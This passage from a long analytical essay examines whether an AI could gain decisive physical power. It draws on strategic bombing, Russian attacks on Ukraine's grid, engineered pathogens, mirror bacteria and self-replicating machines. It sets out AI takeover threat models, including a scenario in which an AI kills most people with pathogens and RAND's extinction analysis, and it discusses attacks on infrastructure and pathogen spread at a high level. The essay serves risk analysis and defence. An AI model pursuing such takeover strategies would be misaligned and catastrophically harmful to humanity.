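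Keeping output low at the largest plant, Leuna, took repeated bombing. Bombers shut it down on 12 May, and several thousand workers had it partly running again in about ten days. A second raid shut it down on 28 May, but by early July it was back to 75 percent of capacity. After a raid on 7 July it restarted in two days. The Allies attacked it 22 times with 18,328 tons of bombs, about one and a half times what they had dropped on the whole ball-bearing industry, and held it to an average of 9 percent of capacity until the end of the war. The bombers could return whenever the workers finished their repairs because long-range fighters now protected them.

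The damage spread to other industries that depended on these plants. Two synthetic plants produced 60 percent of Germany's nitrogen, which explosives need, and by the end of the war the Germans were filling their shells partly with rock salt. The largest synthetic rubber plant stopped because its hydrogen came from Leuna. In early 1945, 1,200 German tanks massed against the Russians on the Vistula ran out of fuel, and the Russians overran them.

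The Survey considered the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in one week of August 1944 and 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. Most industry ran on coal, which could no longer reach the factories.

A modern economy can therefore collapse under bombing, but Germany's collapse took 2.7 million tons of bombs, control of the air and armies closing in from both sides. The economic historians Harrison and Voth call the industrial economy "a tough target" that cracked only after far more time and effort than the Allies had expected. Even then, according to the Survey, Allied troops overran the German front before the full effects of the collapse reached it.

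Better targets might have made the bombing work faster. The Allies never made electricity a main target, partly because they believed Germany could switch power between regions. The Survey found that this belief was wrong and that German officials had feared the Allies would notice. Destroying 45 power stations would have removed almost 40 percent of generating capacity. An AI that planned better than the Allied staffs might have found this weakness in 1943.

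### Ukraine's grid

Russia did choose to attack Ukraine's electricity supply. The first five rows below come from *Ukraine’s Energy Security* (2025) by the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. For the last winter, a Green Deal Ukraina study, reported in UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*, gives a higher figure than the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, does in *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead*. The sources do not all count the same kinds of plant, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

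| Time | Available generating capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| Before the invasion of 2022 | 38 |
| After the first year of war | 19 |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 |
| Before winter 2024–25 | 15 |
| Before winter 2025–26 (expected) | 17.6 |
| During or after winter 2025–26 | 10.5–12 (study) or under 10 (minister) |

Ukraine's electricity demand can reach 18 gigawatts on a cold day. Russian occupation caused some of the early loss of generating capacity, including about 6 gigawatts at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

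In the first winter Russia mostly attacked high-voltage substations, which Ukraine could repair fairly quickly. It later turned to power stations, which take longer to restore, according to Green Deal Ukraina's *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine winter 2025 26*. Russia also struck repaired plants again, as the Allies had done at Leuna. It wrecked the Trypilska plant in spring 2024 and hit it with 19 drones in September 2025, soon after Ukraine had rebuilt it. From October 2025 to early 2026 Russian missiles damaged about 8.5 gigawatts of capacity, and Ukraine restored 3.6.

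Ukraine got through the winter with rolling blackouts, rapid repairs, reserves of equipment and imports. Spare transformers matter because a new one from Austria or Germany can take up to four months to arrive, according to an expert in Ukrinform's *Expert on Ukraine's power system after Russian strikes*. Crews at critical sites are also short of an estimated 25 to 30 percent of their staff.

Ukraine joined its grid to the rest of Europe's in March 2022. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, reports that Ukraine imported 1.26 million megawatt-hours in February 2026, three times the November figure. That averages almost 1.9 gigawatts, close to what the connections can carry. *Lessons from last winter*, by Green Deal Ukraina, reports that imports rose from an average of 775 megawatts to over 1,700 after Ukraine raised its cap on electricity prices on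 17 January. The cold probably contributed, but the higher cap may have brought in nearly as much power as a nuclear reactor produces, with no new construction.

Small generators have helped less than their advocates hoped. Small gas plants, solar panels and wind turbines are harder to find and destroy than a coal-fired station, and by mid-2026 renewable capacity had grown by about 16 percent. But solar panels produce little power in November, and Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, a former head of the national grid company, calls the programme for dispersed generation a virtual failure, according to Focus' *Рекорды есть, стабильности нет*. RBC-Ukraine's *МЭА рекомендует Украине установить прайс-кэпы на определенном уровне* reports that the IEA thinks the quickest gain this winter would come from connecting generators Ukraine has already received.

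In late 2026 Ukraine's grid was still working, but badly. The think tank DiXi Group expects a shortfall of up to 2.57 gigawatts this winter even without serious new damage to power stations, and up to 6.67 gigawatts if heavier attacks coincide with severe cold. The milder forecast leaves out the effect of strikes on substations, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*. In November the energy company DTEK restored power to nearly eight million households in Kyiv and four regions, according to UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* (2026). Many of them had probably lost it more than once. Kyiv had emergency blackouts on 2 December.

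Ukraine has had advantages that Germany lacked. Its air defences still work, and its allies make transformers and electricity in places Russia does not bomb. Russia has held back from destroying the three nuclear plants that Ukraine still runs, which provided about half of its remaining generating capacity in 2025. A weapon that hit every country at once would leave no ally able to send spare parts, and its owner might not show the same restraint.

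### How fast an economy can recover

Suppose an attack destroys 90 percent of a country's industrial capacity, and the remaining 10 percent doubles every three months as surviving factories make parts for the others. Capacity after *t* months, as a percentage of the original, is

10 × 2^(*t*/3).

Output that starts at 10 percent of normal and doubles every three months reaches 20 percent after three months, 40 after six and 80 after nine. It reaches 100 percent when 2^(*t*/3) = 10, so *t* = 3 × log₂10, or about ten months. Over those ten months the country produces about 39 percent of its normal output. It falls roughly six months of production short, which it has to do without or cover from stocks. An attacker with an army ready to invade in the first three months would face a country at no more than a fifth of its normal capacity.

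Recovery takes longer if the attacker keeps striking. If he destroys about 21 percent of whatever is standing each month, he cancels the regrowth. These later strikes are much easier than the first attack, because 21 percent of a ruined economy is only about 2.6 percent of its original capacity. But he must continue them for as long as he wants the country to stay weak, and by then the defenders have studied his weapon.

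Doubling in three months is also optimistic for a power system under attack. Ukraine's capacity grew from 12 gigawatts in spring 2024 to an expected 17.6 by October 2025, a rate that would double it in about two and a half years. Leuna's workers were much faster, but they were repairing a plant whose parts had mostly survived.

### Chokepoints and shared weaknesses

A society recovers only as fast as it can replace essential parts. Large transformers are hard to replace quickly because few factories make them, usually to order. If dozens of countries lost theirs in the same month, the last to be supplied might wait years. Production of advanced chips is even more concentrated. Most of the best chips come from a few factories in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A new chip factory takes years to build.

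Olson's argument applies to chips too. Destroying the factories would not stop the chips that already exist, and a government could move them from games and advertising to essential work. An attack on Taiwan's factories would therefore do its harm slowly, and matter most in a long contest to build more computers. A loss of electricity is harder to cope with, because a country can store only a little of it and almost everything else stops without it.

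Dispersal and spare parts give little protection against common-mode failure, because the spares share the weakness. A hospital might have three backup generators, each with a 10 percent chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three draw on one fuel tank, and the fuel has a 5 percent chance of being bad, the chance of losing all three rises to about 5.1 percent, about fifty times as high. A fourth generator would reduce it only to about 5.0 percent, but a second tank with fuel from another supplier would help a great deal.

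Separate targets can fail together if they share a supply or a weakness. Germany's rubber plants failed when they lost hydrogen from Leuna, and Ukraine's many gas-fired boilers and power plants all depend on gas fields that Russia also bombs. Computers running the same software can also fail together, as millions did in 2024 after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. A new pathogen can likewise sicken many people at once if none of them is immune.

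Using several types of equipment helps protect against attacks that exploit a shared flaw, but it slows repairs and production. Crews who look after six kinds of transformer need six sets of spares, and Speer's ministry raised aircraft output partly by building fewer types. A defender has to guess whether the next attack will exploit such a flaw or destroy equipment faster than they can replace it.

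### Refuges and recovery

If an attack ruined most of the world, some places would do better than others. In 2020 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, researchers in New Zealand, ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland as the most suitable island refuges from an extreme pandemic, because a remote island that produces its own food and energy can close its borders. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how the kind of substitution Olson described, on a much larger scale, could feed people after crops or industry fail, for example by turning paper mills and breweries into food factories.

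In *No Place to Hide* (2026), Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, including Boyd and several ALLFED researchers, reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, cyberattacks and other catastrophes. They found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did best across the widest range, but it would still need trade. Isolation, food production, good government and decentralisation came up most often as helpful, though they can conflict with each other. The evidence is weaker than the number of documents suggests, because the team counted a factor even if only one source mentioned it once, and inferred some of the countries they name from general features rather than from studies of those countries.

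Most of the hazards in this literature, such as a volcanic eruption that darkens the sky, strike once and are not followed by attacks on the survivors. An attacker who wanted lasting control could bomb Australia's ports repeatedly, as the Allies bombed the Leuna fuel plant. Australia would be an easier target than Germany was, because it imports most of its fuel by sea. Its remoteness would protect it best against an attacker who had used up his weapons in the first strike, or whose weapon needed travellers to carry it there.

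## Engineered pathogens

A contagious pathogen travels with the people it infects and copies itself inside them, whereas Germany had to build its V-2s one at a time. This ability to self-copy is the main reason writers on AI takeover name pathogens more often than any other weapon. If 100 people carry a new disease, infections double every four days, and nothing slows the spread, the total passes a billion after about 93 days. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, an AI system kills most of humanity with contagious pathogens in 2030 and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

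An outbreak may also look natural, so its victims may not know whom to blame. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists the loss of confident attribution as one of four ways AI could make deterrence fail. A state that attacked the whole world would find it harder to hide, because its own people would have to stay well while everyone else fell ill.

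### What slows an epidemic

Epidemiologists measure contagion with the reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If *R* is 3, an epidemic starts to shrink once two-thirds of the population have caught the disease, because each carrier then meets too few people who can still catch it. The epidemic goes on infecting people as it shrinks. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes with everyone else, the share *z* of people who ever catch the disease satisfies

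*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*).

For *R* = 3, the model predicts that 94 percent of people would be infected. If the disease killed 99 percent of them, about 93 percent of humanity would die and some 560 million people would survive. Real epidemics usually infect fewer people than the model predicts.

A severe disease can hinder its own spread by confining people to bed or killing them before they infect many others. SARS killed almost a tenth of the roughly 8,000 people recorded as having it in 2003. Patients were most infectious when they were already very ill, so health officials were able to end the epidemic within months by finding and isolating them. But a disease can be both severe and widespread if it kills slowly. Before treatment existed, HIV killed nearly everyone who caught it, but usually after years of good health in which they could pass it on. It has killed more than 40 million people.

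People's immune systems also differ. About one in a hundred people of northern European descent has two copies of a gene variant that protects them against the most common strains of HIV. An attacker who wanted to infect everybody would have to overcome every such difference.

People also stay at home when they fear a disease. Many Americans began doing so in March 2020 before their governors told them to, though COVID-19 killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people who caught it. A disease that killed half would keep far more people at home. This would slow the epidemic, but the people who run power stations and deliver food would stay home too.

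A community that closes its borders early may escape an epidemic completely. In 1918 American Samoa kept infected ships out and recorded no deaths from influenza. Neighbouring Western Samoa, under New Zealand's control, let one infected ship land and lost about a fifth of its people.

### Australian rabbits

In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control the wild rabbits that European settlers had introduced. The mosquito-borne virus killed about 99.8 percent of the rabbits it infected. It spread across their whole Australian range within five years, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, and cut their numbers by more than 90 percent, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*.

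Within two years slightly milder strains dominated, even though Australia kept releasing the original virus. These strains still killed 90 to 99 percent of infected rabbits, and the strains that later dominated killed 60 to 95 percent. Milder strains spread better because a rabbit that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. The mildest strains spread poorly because the rabbits' immune systems could control them, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*. The rabbits were also evolving resistance by 1952. The virus then evolved to overcome that resistance, and some strains from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original, according to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*.

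The myxoma virus initially killed 99.8 percent of the rabbits it infected in Australia, but it failed to exterminate them, even though they had no medicine and could not understand the threat. Rabbit numbers partly recovered, and in the 1990s Australia turned to a second virus.

Resistance like the rabbits' would spread too slowly in humans to help during an attack. Rabbits breed within months of birth, while resistance in humans would take many generations to spread. A virus becomes milder when killing its host reduces its chances to spread, so a virus that spreads mainly before its victims fall ill is under little selection to become milder. More generally, the owner of a contagious weapon loses control of it. Two years after the release, most of the virus in the field was no longer the strain that Australia had chosen.

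### The worst human epidemics

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351. England, still under the same king, was fighting France again by 1355. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3 percent of the world's population, and sickened soldiers on both sides of the First World War. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, or roughly 0.2 percent of the world's population.

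The indigenous peoples of the Americas suffered far worse. The Western Abenaki, of present-day New England and Quebec, lost about 98 percent of their people after several European diseases reached them together. These epidemics are the closest disease has come to deciding who held a continent, but they were accompanied by largely immune newcomers who kept arriving by ship to take the land. In Mexico, too, smallpox helped Cortés because he had an army outside Tenochtitlan.

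### Could a pathogen kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND examined the extreme case, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to, and considered nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

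A RAND team judged that pathogens were a plausible extinction threat and that nuclear war was not. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team thought deliberate design might push lethality close to 100 percent. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and reaching them would require further attacks. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's conclusion that the team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, "but we cannot rule out the possibility."

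In any of the three scenarios, the AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, be able to keep running without human maintainers, and be able to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose. The team also noted that a less lethal pathogen might be enough if the attacker used nuclear weapons against the surviving population centres. The pathogen would then not be decisive on its own, because the attacker would also need a nuclear arsenal.

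The RAND study relies on the careful reasoning of three people, who could not test their judgements about lethality. The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis easy to defend, since almost no scenario for a future technology is conclusive.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, objected that RAND had asked the wrong question. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and a country of nine million surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI would likewise need only to break resistance, and could decide afterwards what to do with the survivors. It is right to distinguish control from extinction. But in 1940 a German army was already in the Netherlands, and Germany could promise to spare the next city if the Dutch gave up, which an attacker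 could not do after releasing a contagious disease.

### Mirror bacteria

A proposed organism, the mirror bacterium, might escape several of the usual limits. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and every known organism uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), 38 scientists warned against making one. Some of them later wrote in Think Global Health that someone could build such bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and that these might resist many human immune defences. A release from the J. Craig Venter Institute, *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), also describes risks to animals, plants and the environment.

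Katarzyna Adamala had been trying to make mirror cells. She now fears they could cause irreversible ecological damage and loss of life, and told Scientific American that she could list the remaining steps to making one. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so researchers infer the danger from how immune systems recognise ordinary microbes. Several of the people best placed to build one decided not to, which is fairly strong evidence that they take the inference seriously.

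Mirror bacteria would make a poor weapon for anyone who hoped to rule afterwards. If the fears about them are justified, the bacteria would threaten the owner's people and crops as much as anyone else's, perhaps permanently.

### The vaccine and the hundred days

In the world wars, scientists often understood a new weapon quickly but needed months to produce the countermeasure. The same thing happened with vaccines in 2020.

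| Event | Date | Days since the genetic sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna settles the design of its vaccine | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech begin their large trial | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech report that their vaccine works | 9 November 2020 | 303 |
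| Britain authorises the Pfizer vaccine | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
| Half the world's people have had one dose | About November 2021 | About 22 months |

A cleverer designer could have saved at most two days on the second row. Testing and manufacturing took almost all the remaining time. Researchers also had a head start, because they had already worked on vaccines against two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. A difficult virus can take much longer. Scientists identified HIV in 1983, and there is still no vaccine.

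The 100 Days Mission is a plan to have a vaccine authorised and ready for production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, proposed the plan, and the G7 countries backed it in 2021. It calls for doing most of the work beforehand, by developing prototype vaccines for each family of viruses likely to cause a pandemic and keeping trial sites and factories ready. It would help least against a pathogen unlike those the prototypes target, and a superintelligence might choose such a pathogen.

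Even 100 days is a long time at the start of an epidemic. Suppose officials recognise a disease when 1,000 people have caught it, and the total doubles every week. After 100 days, about 20 million people have caught it. If people slow the doubling time to three weeks, the total after 100 days is about 27,000. A vaccine that took 326 days would then arrive when about 47 million people, fewer than 1 percent of the world's population, had caught the disease.

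### Masks, clean air and early warning

Defenders can slow a disease before they understand it. A good mask, like the box respirator of the First World War, can filter out a threat nobody has identified yet. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, look for physical measures that would protect civilians against the most difficult biological threats. The programmer Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues in *My response to AI 2027* that ventilation, air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light and automatic testing would make the AI's "clean victory" in that scenario much less realistic.

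In such a scenario AI systems would be designing the defences too, and hostile ones could design them badly. This is a serious problem for new drugs, which few people can check, but less so for air filters, which anyone with a particle counter can test. The greater difficulty is the money and labour a government would need to fit out millions of schools, offices and buses before it knew that an attack was coming. Governments are reluctant to spend heavily on a threat that may never arrive.

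RAND (2025) separates a fast outbreak of a lethal disease from a silent one that infects much of the population before anyone has symptoms. Doctors would notice the first quickly, but detecting the second requires monitoring people who feel well. Laboratories can do this by sequencing all the genetic material in sewage, which may reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. If infections double every week, detecting the disease three weeks earlier means responding when there are an eighth as many. The warning is useless if nobody acts on it, as Israel found in 1973 with warnings of war.

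AI should help most with this early warning, because it requires finding an unusual signal in an enormous amount of data. AI could also find drugs that work against many viruses and predict which vaccine designs deserve a trial. It can do less to shorten trials, because volunteers need time to develop immunity and be exposed to the disease. It can do least for ventilation, which depends on people installing equipment. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND exercises in which participants faced a viral threat that AI had made possible and proposed better biological surveillance, among other capabilities.

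### What AI has given attackers

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend eight weeks on tasks that stood in for making a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet and the rest to use both the internet and the leading chatbots, with some of the chatbots' safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 percent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance.

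So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with chatbots got further at almost every intermediate step. The team afterwards pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source. Newer chatbots are much better, and the trial tested beginners, not trained biologists or an AI running a laboratory through robots.

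Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded earlier, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that existing models could already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon. They relied on what the models could explain, while Hong's team measured what hands-on work people could then do. Much of the disagreement probably comes from that difference in evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models in 2025 because of biological or chemical risks. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had no definitive proof that the models were dangerous but could not rule it out. The report also cites one developer's study, in which AI without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks chosen to stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, and a test in which a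 model did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

It is unclear how much AI raises the overall risk of engineered pathogens. The need for equipment, materials and practical skill still hinders attackers. Defenders can screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for new diseases, reduce indoor transmission and develop broad antivirals, often with AI's help. But many safeguards are untested, and users can remove them from models with published weights. Of 375 specialised biological AI tools in one survey, only 3 percent had any safeguards. The same tools also help medical researchers, so restricting them would hinder medical research.

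An attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect billions of people. But defenders can work openly in thousands of laboratories and share what they find. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* adds that few people want to use disease as a weapon, and that even those who do may not want the worst possible disease. However, it suggests the danger might be especially high in a war between great powers.

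### An owner who can fall ill

Japan's army used disease as a weapon in China in the early 1940s, and one attack reportedly killed about 1,700 of its own soldiers. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme but never used the weapons in war.

A state planning a worldwide attack would have to protect its own people first. In 2021 Israel, which vaccinated faster than almost any other country, needed more than two months of open campaigning to give half of its nine million people a first dose. A larger country could hardly do the same in secret, or explain its reasons if people noticed. The protection might not last either, as the Omicron variant of COVID-19 spread widely among vaccinated people within a year of the first authorised vaccine. The victims could still retaliate, because the crews of missile submarines spend weeks or months at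 sea and would be among the last infected.

The owner might try to bargain with a vaccine that nobody else had. That would work only until other laboratories produced their own, and bargaining would show every nuclear power whom to blame.

For these reasons, engineered pathogens look much more useful for destruction than for rule. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, thinks the main danger from AGI is that it could put biological and other weapons of mass destruction in the hands of individuals and small groups. Such a group might kill millions of people but would still have no means of governing the survivors.

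A hostile AI avoids the biggest of these problems because it cannot catch the disease, but it would still need someone to keep its power on. The RAND team argued that after enough deaths the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down." To outlast its victims, the AI would first need machines that could run power stations, repair computers and make spare parts without human help. If it had such machines, the pathogen would be only part of its advantage, and perhaps not the largest part.

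## Self-replicating machines

Unlike a pathogen, a self-replicating machine would not need a living host. In principle it could turn rock, air or forest into copies of itself, which its owner could then use to make weapons. Some writers imagine robots smaller than bacteria, others whole factories.

### Growth and closure

A stock of machines that copies itself at a steady pace grows as

*M*(*t*) = *M*₀ × 2^(*t*/*Td*),

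where *M*₀ is the starting mass, *t* is the time elapsed and *Td* is the doubling time. Suppose someone builds a 100-tonne seed factory in a desert and wants a billion tonnes of machinery, which is ten million times as much. This takes about 23 doublings. With a doubling time of one year the owner waits 23 years, and with a doubling time of one month he waits about two. One kilogram of microscopic machines needs about 49 doublings to match the roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things. At 20 minutes per doubling, close to the pace of the fastest bacteria, that takes about 16 hours. Some estimates of living carbon are twice as high, but this adds only one doubling.

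Bacteria have never kept doubling indefinitely, because they run out of food or space. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that real replicators would wear out, suffer damage or stop copying themselves to do other work.

The supply of parts that the machines cannot make also limits their growth. Closure is the share of its parts and materials that a replicating system can make itself. A factory with 95 percent closure needs 5 tonnes of outside parts for each 100 tonnes it adds. If the outside world can supply only 10,000 tonnes of those parts a year, the factory can add at most 200,000 tonnes a year, however large it has become. Once it reaches that limit, its growth is no longer exponential, and adding a billion tonnes would take 5,000 years. At 99.9 percent closure, it would take 100 years.

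### Machines smaller than bacteria

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule. He warned that runaway ones might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a danger soon known as grey goo. Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, estimated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) that the smallest machine able to digest living matter would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If heat were not a limit, its descendants could consume the biosphere in about two hours. Wind would need weeks to carry them around the world from one place, but an attacker who released them at a million places could cut this to 40 minutes.

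Heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of such machines would release about 100 megajoules, so converting all 5 trillion tonnes of living matter would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. Over 20 months, that would average about 10¹⁶ watts, some 500 times humanity's energy use, and warm the Earth's surface by about 4°C. Faster conversion would cause more warming, and the machines could not finish in much less than a few weeks without boiling the water in the material they consumed. Freitas thought 4°C was near the threshold for immediate detection. Scientists can now measure much smaller changes in the planet's heat balance, so they would notice much earlier.

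The argument depends heavily on the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler calculated that nearly reversible chemistry might need only a thousandth as much, so the last doubling could finish in about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. McCluskey (2000) objected on a mailing list that replicators could release their heat in ways that don't slow their spread.

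A bigger weakness is that an attacker could kill people without consuming the biosphere. Freitas also considered machines that multiply quietly, then stop copying and start destroying. He estimated that machines weighing 0.06 percent of a person's body mass, about 40 grams, could kill in one second. Enough machines to kill eight billion people would weigh about 340,000 tonnes, and building them would release as much heat as humanity's energy use does in half an hour. Satellites looking for a warming planet would probably miss this. As a defence, Freitas proposed putting monitoring machines inside people's bodies.

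Freitas also analyzed "grey dust", airborne machines that build themselves from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. One machine's descendants would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days, so defenders who detected the dust at 1 percent would have about three and a half hours. At the same growth rate, detecting it when it was a million times scarcer would add only about ten and a half hours. Defenders would have to notice the dust, identify it and launch a countermeasure that was already prepared. Freitas proposed using 88,000 tonnes of non-replicating robots that would sweep the air with nets.

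In another mailing-list reply, Yudkowsky (2000), a writer on AI risk, agreed with the programmer Hal Finney that this was unbalanced, because the defenders would have some of the most sophisticated nanotechnology imaginable while the attackers' machines could not match the efficiency of green plants. Bradbury (2000) replied that existing infrared sensors could already find very small hot spots. He was probably right about slow growth in one place, but finding a hot spot would not ensure that 88,000 tonnes of nets were ready.

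### Could anyone build them?

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world," according to Freitas and Merkle. One of his objections, which he called "fat fingers", was that an assembler would have to hold every atom near the reaction site to control a reaction, and its manipulators, themselves made of atoms, would not all fit. The other, "sticky fingers", was that the atoms would cling to the manipulator instead of letting go.

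In an exchange with Smalley in the chemistry magazine C&EN (2003), Drexler replied that assemblers would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do, rather than pick up individual atoms. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that a machine dependent on water could not make steel or silicon chips. Drexler did not accept that controlled chemistry needs water, and in a 2004 letter he wrote that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse that argument (Foresight Institute, *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, 2004).

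Drexler had the better argument about water, since chemists routinely make complex molecules in dry solvents. Freitas and Merkle also point out that Smalley's objections concern building with single molecules, not self-replication, which living cells already do with molecular machinery. But answering an objection doesn't show that a machine would work, and more than twenty years later nobody has built an assembler. Neither Drexler nor Smalley settled the question that matters for a weapon, which is whether machines could be much tougher than bacteria and use a much wider range of food while still copying themselves as quickly.

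Drexler meanwhile lost interest in replicators that forage for themselves. With Chris Phoenix he published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in 2004. Drexler (2004), *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarises its message that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. A small factory bolted to a bench could build parts for another factory on instruction, without carrying its own blueprint or digesting its surroundings. It could not escape and spread in the wild, but its owner could still order it to make more factories, so the growth equation would still apply. Drexler complained that the fear of grey goo had drawn attention away from strategic competition.

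### NASA's factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980 a NASA team studied replication at the scale of ordinary machines. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) contains the team's plan for a 100-tonne seed factory on the Moon. Robots would mine and refine the soil, make parts and assemble a copy of the whole plant in about a year. According to the summary of the chapter on the factory, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), people on Earth could control and reprogram the plant.

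According to the study, closure of 90 to 96 percent was a realistic goal. The other 4 to 10 tonnes of each 100-tonne copy would come from Earth, mainly light parts that are hard to make, such as microchips, bearings and precision instruments. This works well on the Moon, where launching 90 fewer tonnes saves a lot of money. It is much less useful to an attacker, because whoever makes the chips can stop the growth by refusing to sell them.

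The evidence for those percentages was also limited. The team argued that lunar soil contained the necessary elements and that a few general-purpose machines could shape most parts. It acknowledged that a rigorous proof would need a list of every screw, spring and bearing in the factory, along with a way to make each one. Nobody has completed such a list. A later lunar proposal would start with about 12 tonnes of remotely operated equipment that could make only some of its own parts, and raise that share over about 20 years.

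### The industrial explosion

A whole economy has much higher closure than any factory, since it makes nearly everything it uses. It grows slowly partly because it cannot manufacture workers. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the think tank Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that sufficiently capable AI and robots would remove that limit. They describe three stages. AI would first direct human workers through phones and cameras, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually machines might shrink to the molecular scale.

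The paper estimates the robots' initial doubling time in two ways. First, American manufacturers produce about $2.6 trillion of value a year with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they could replace that stock in about two years, or perhaps one if AI ran the factories better. Second, a humanoid robot that costs $100,000, works day and night and does as much as six ordinary labourers earns $240,000 a year, which pays for another robot in five months. Building new factories would lengthen this to a year or two, and cheap AI engineers would shorten it again. The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but an appendix gives "a few years".

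Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure from US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and it reinvested everything. His longer analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, gives a growth rate of 0.59 a year after allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, which means a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.59, or about 1.2 years. This rises to about 2.2 years if people keep a plausible share of output to live on. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months by also letting producers change their methods, for example by building cheaper plants that wear out sooner.

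These speeds apply to an economy that already consists mostly of mines, machine shops and power plants. Building such an economy takes longer. Binder expects the first doubling to take several years for total output, partly because machine tools are scarce, and about four years for electricity generation.

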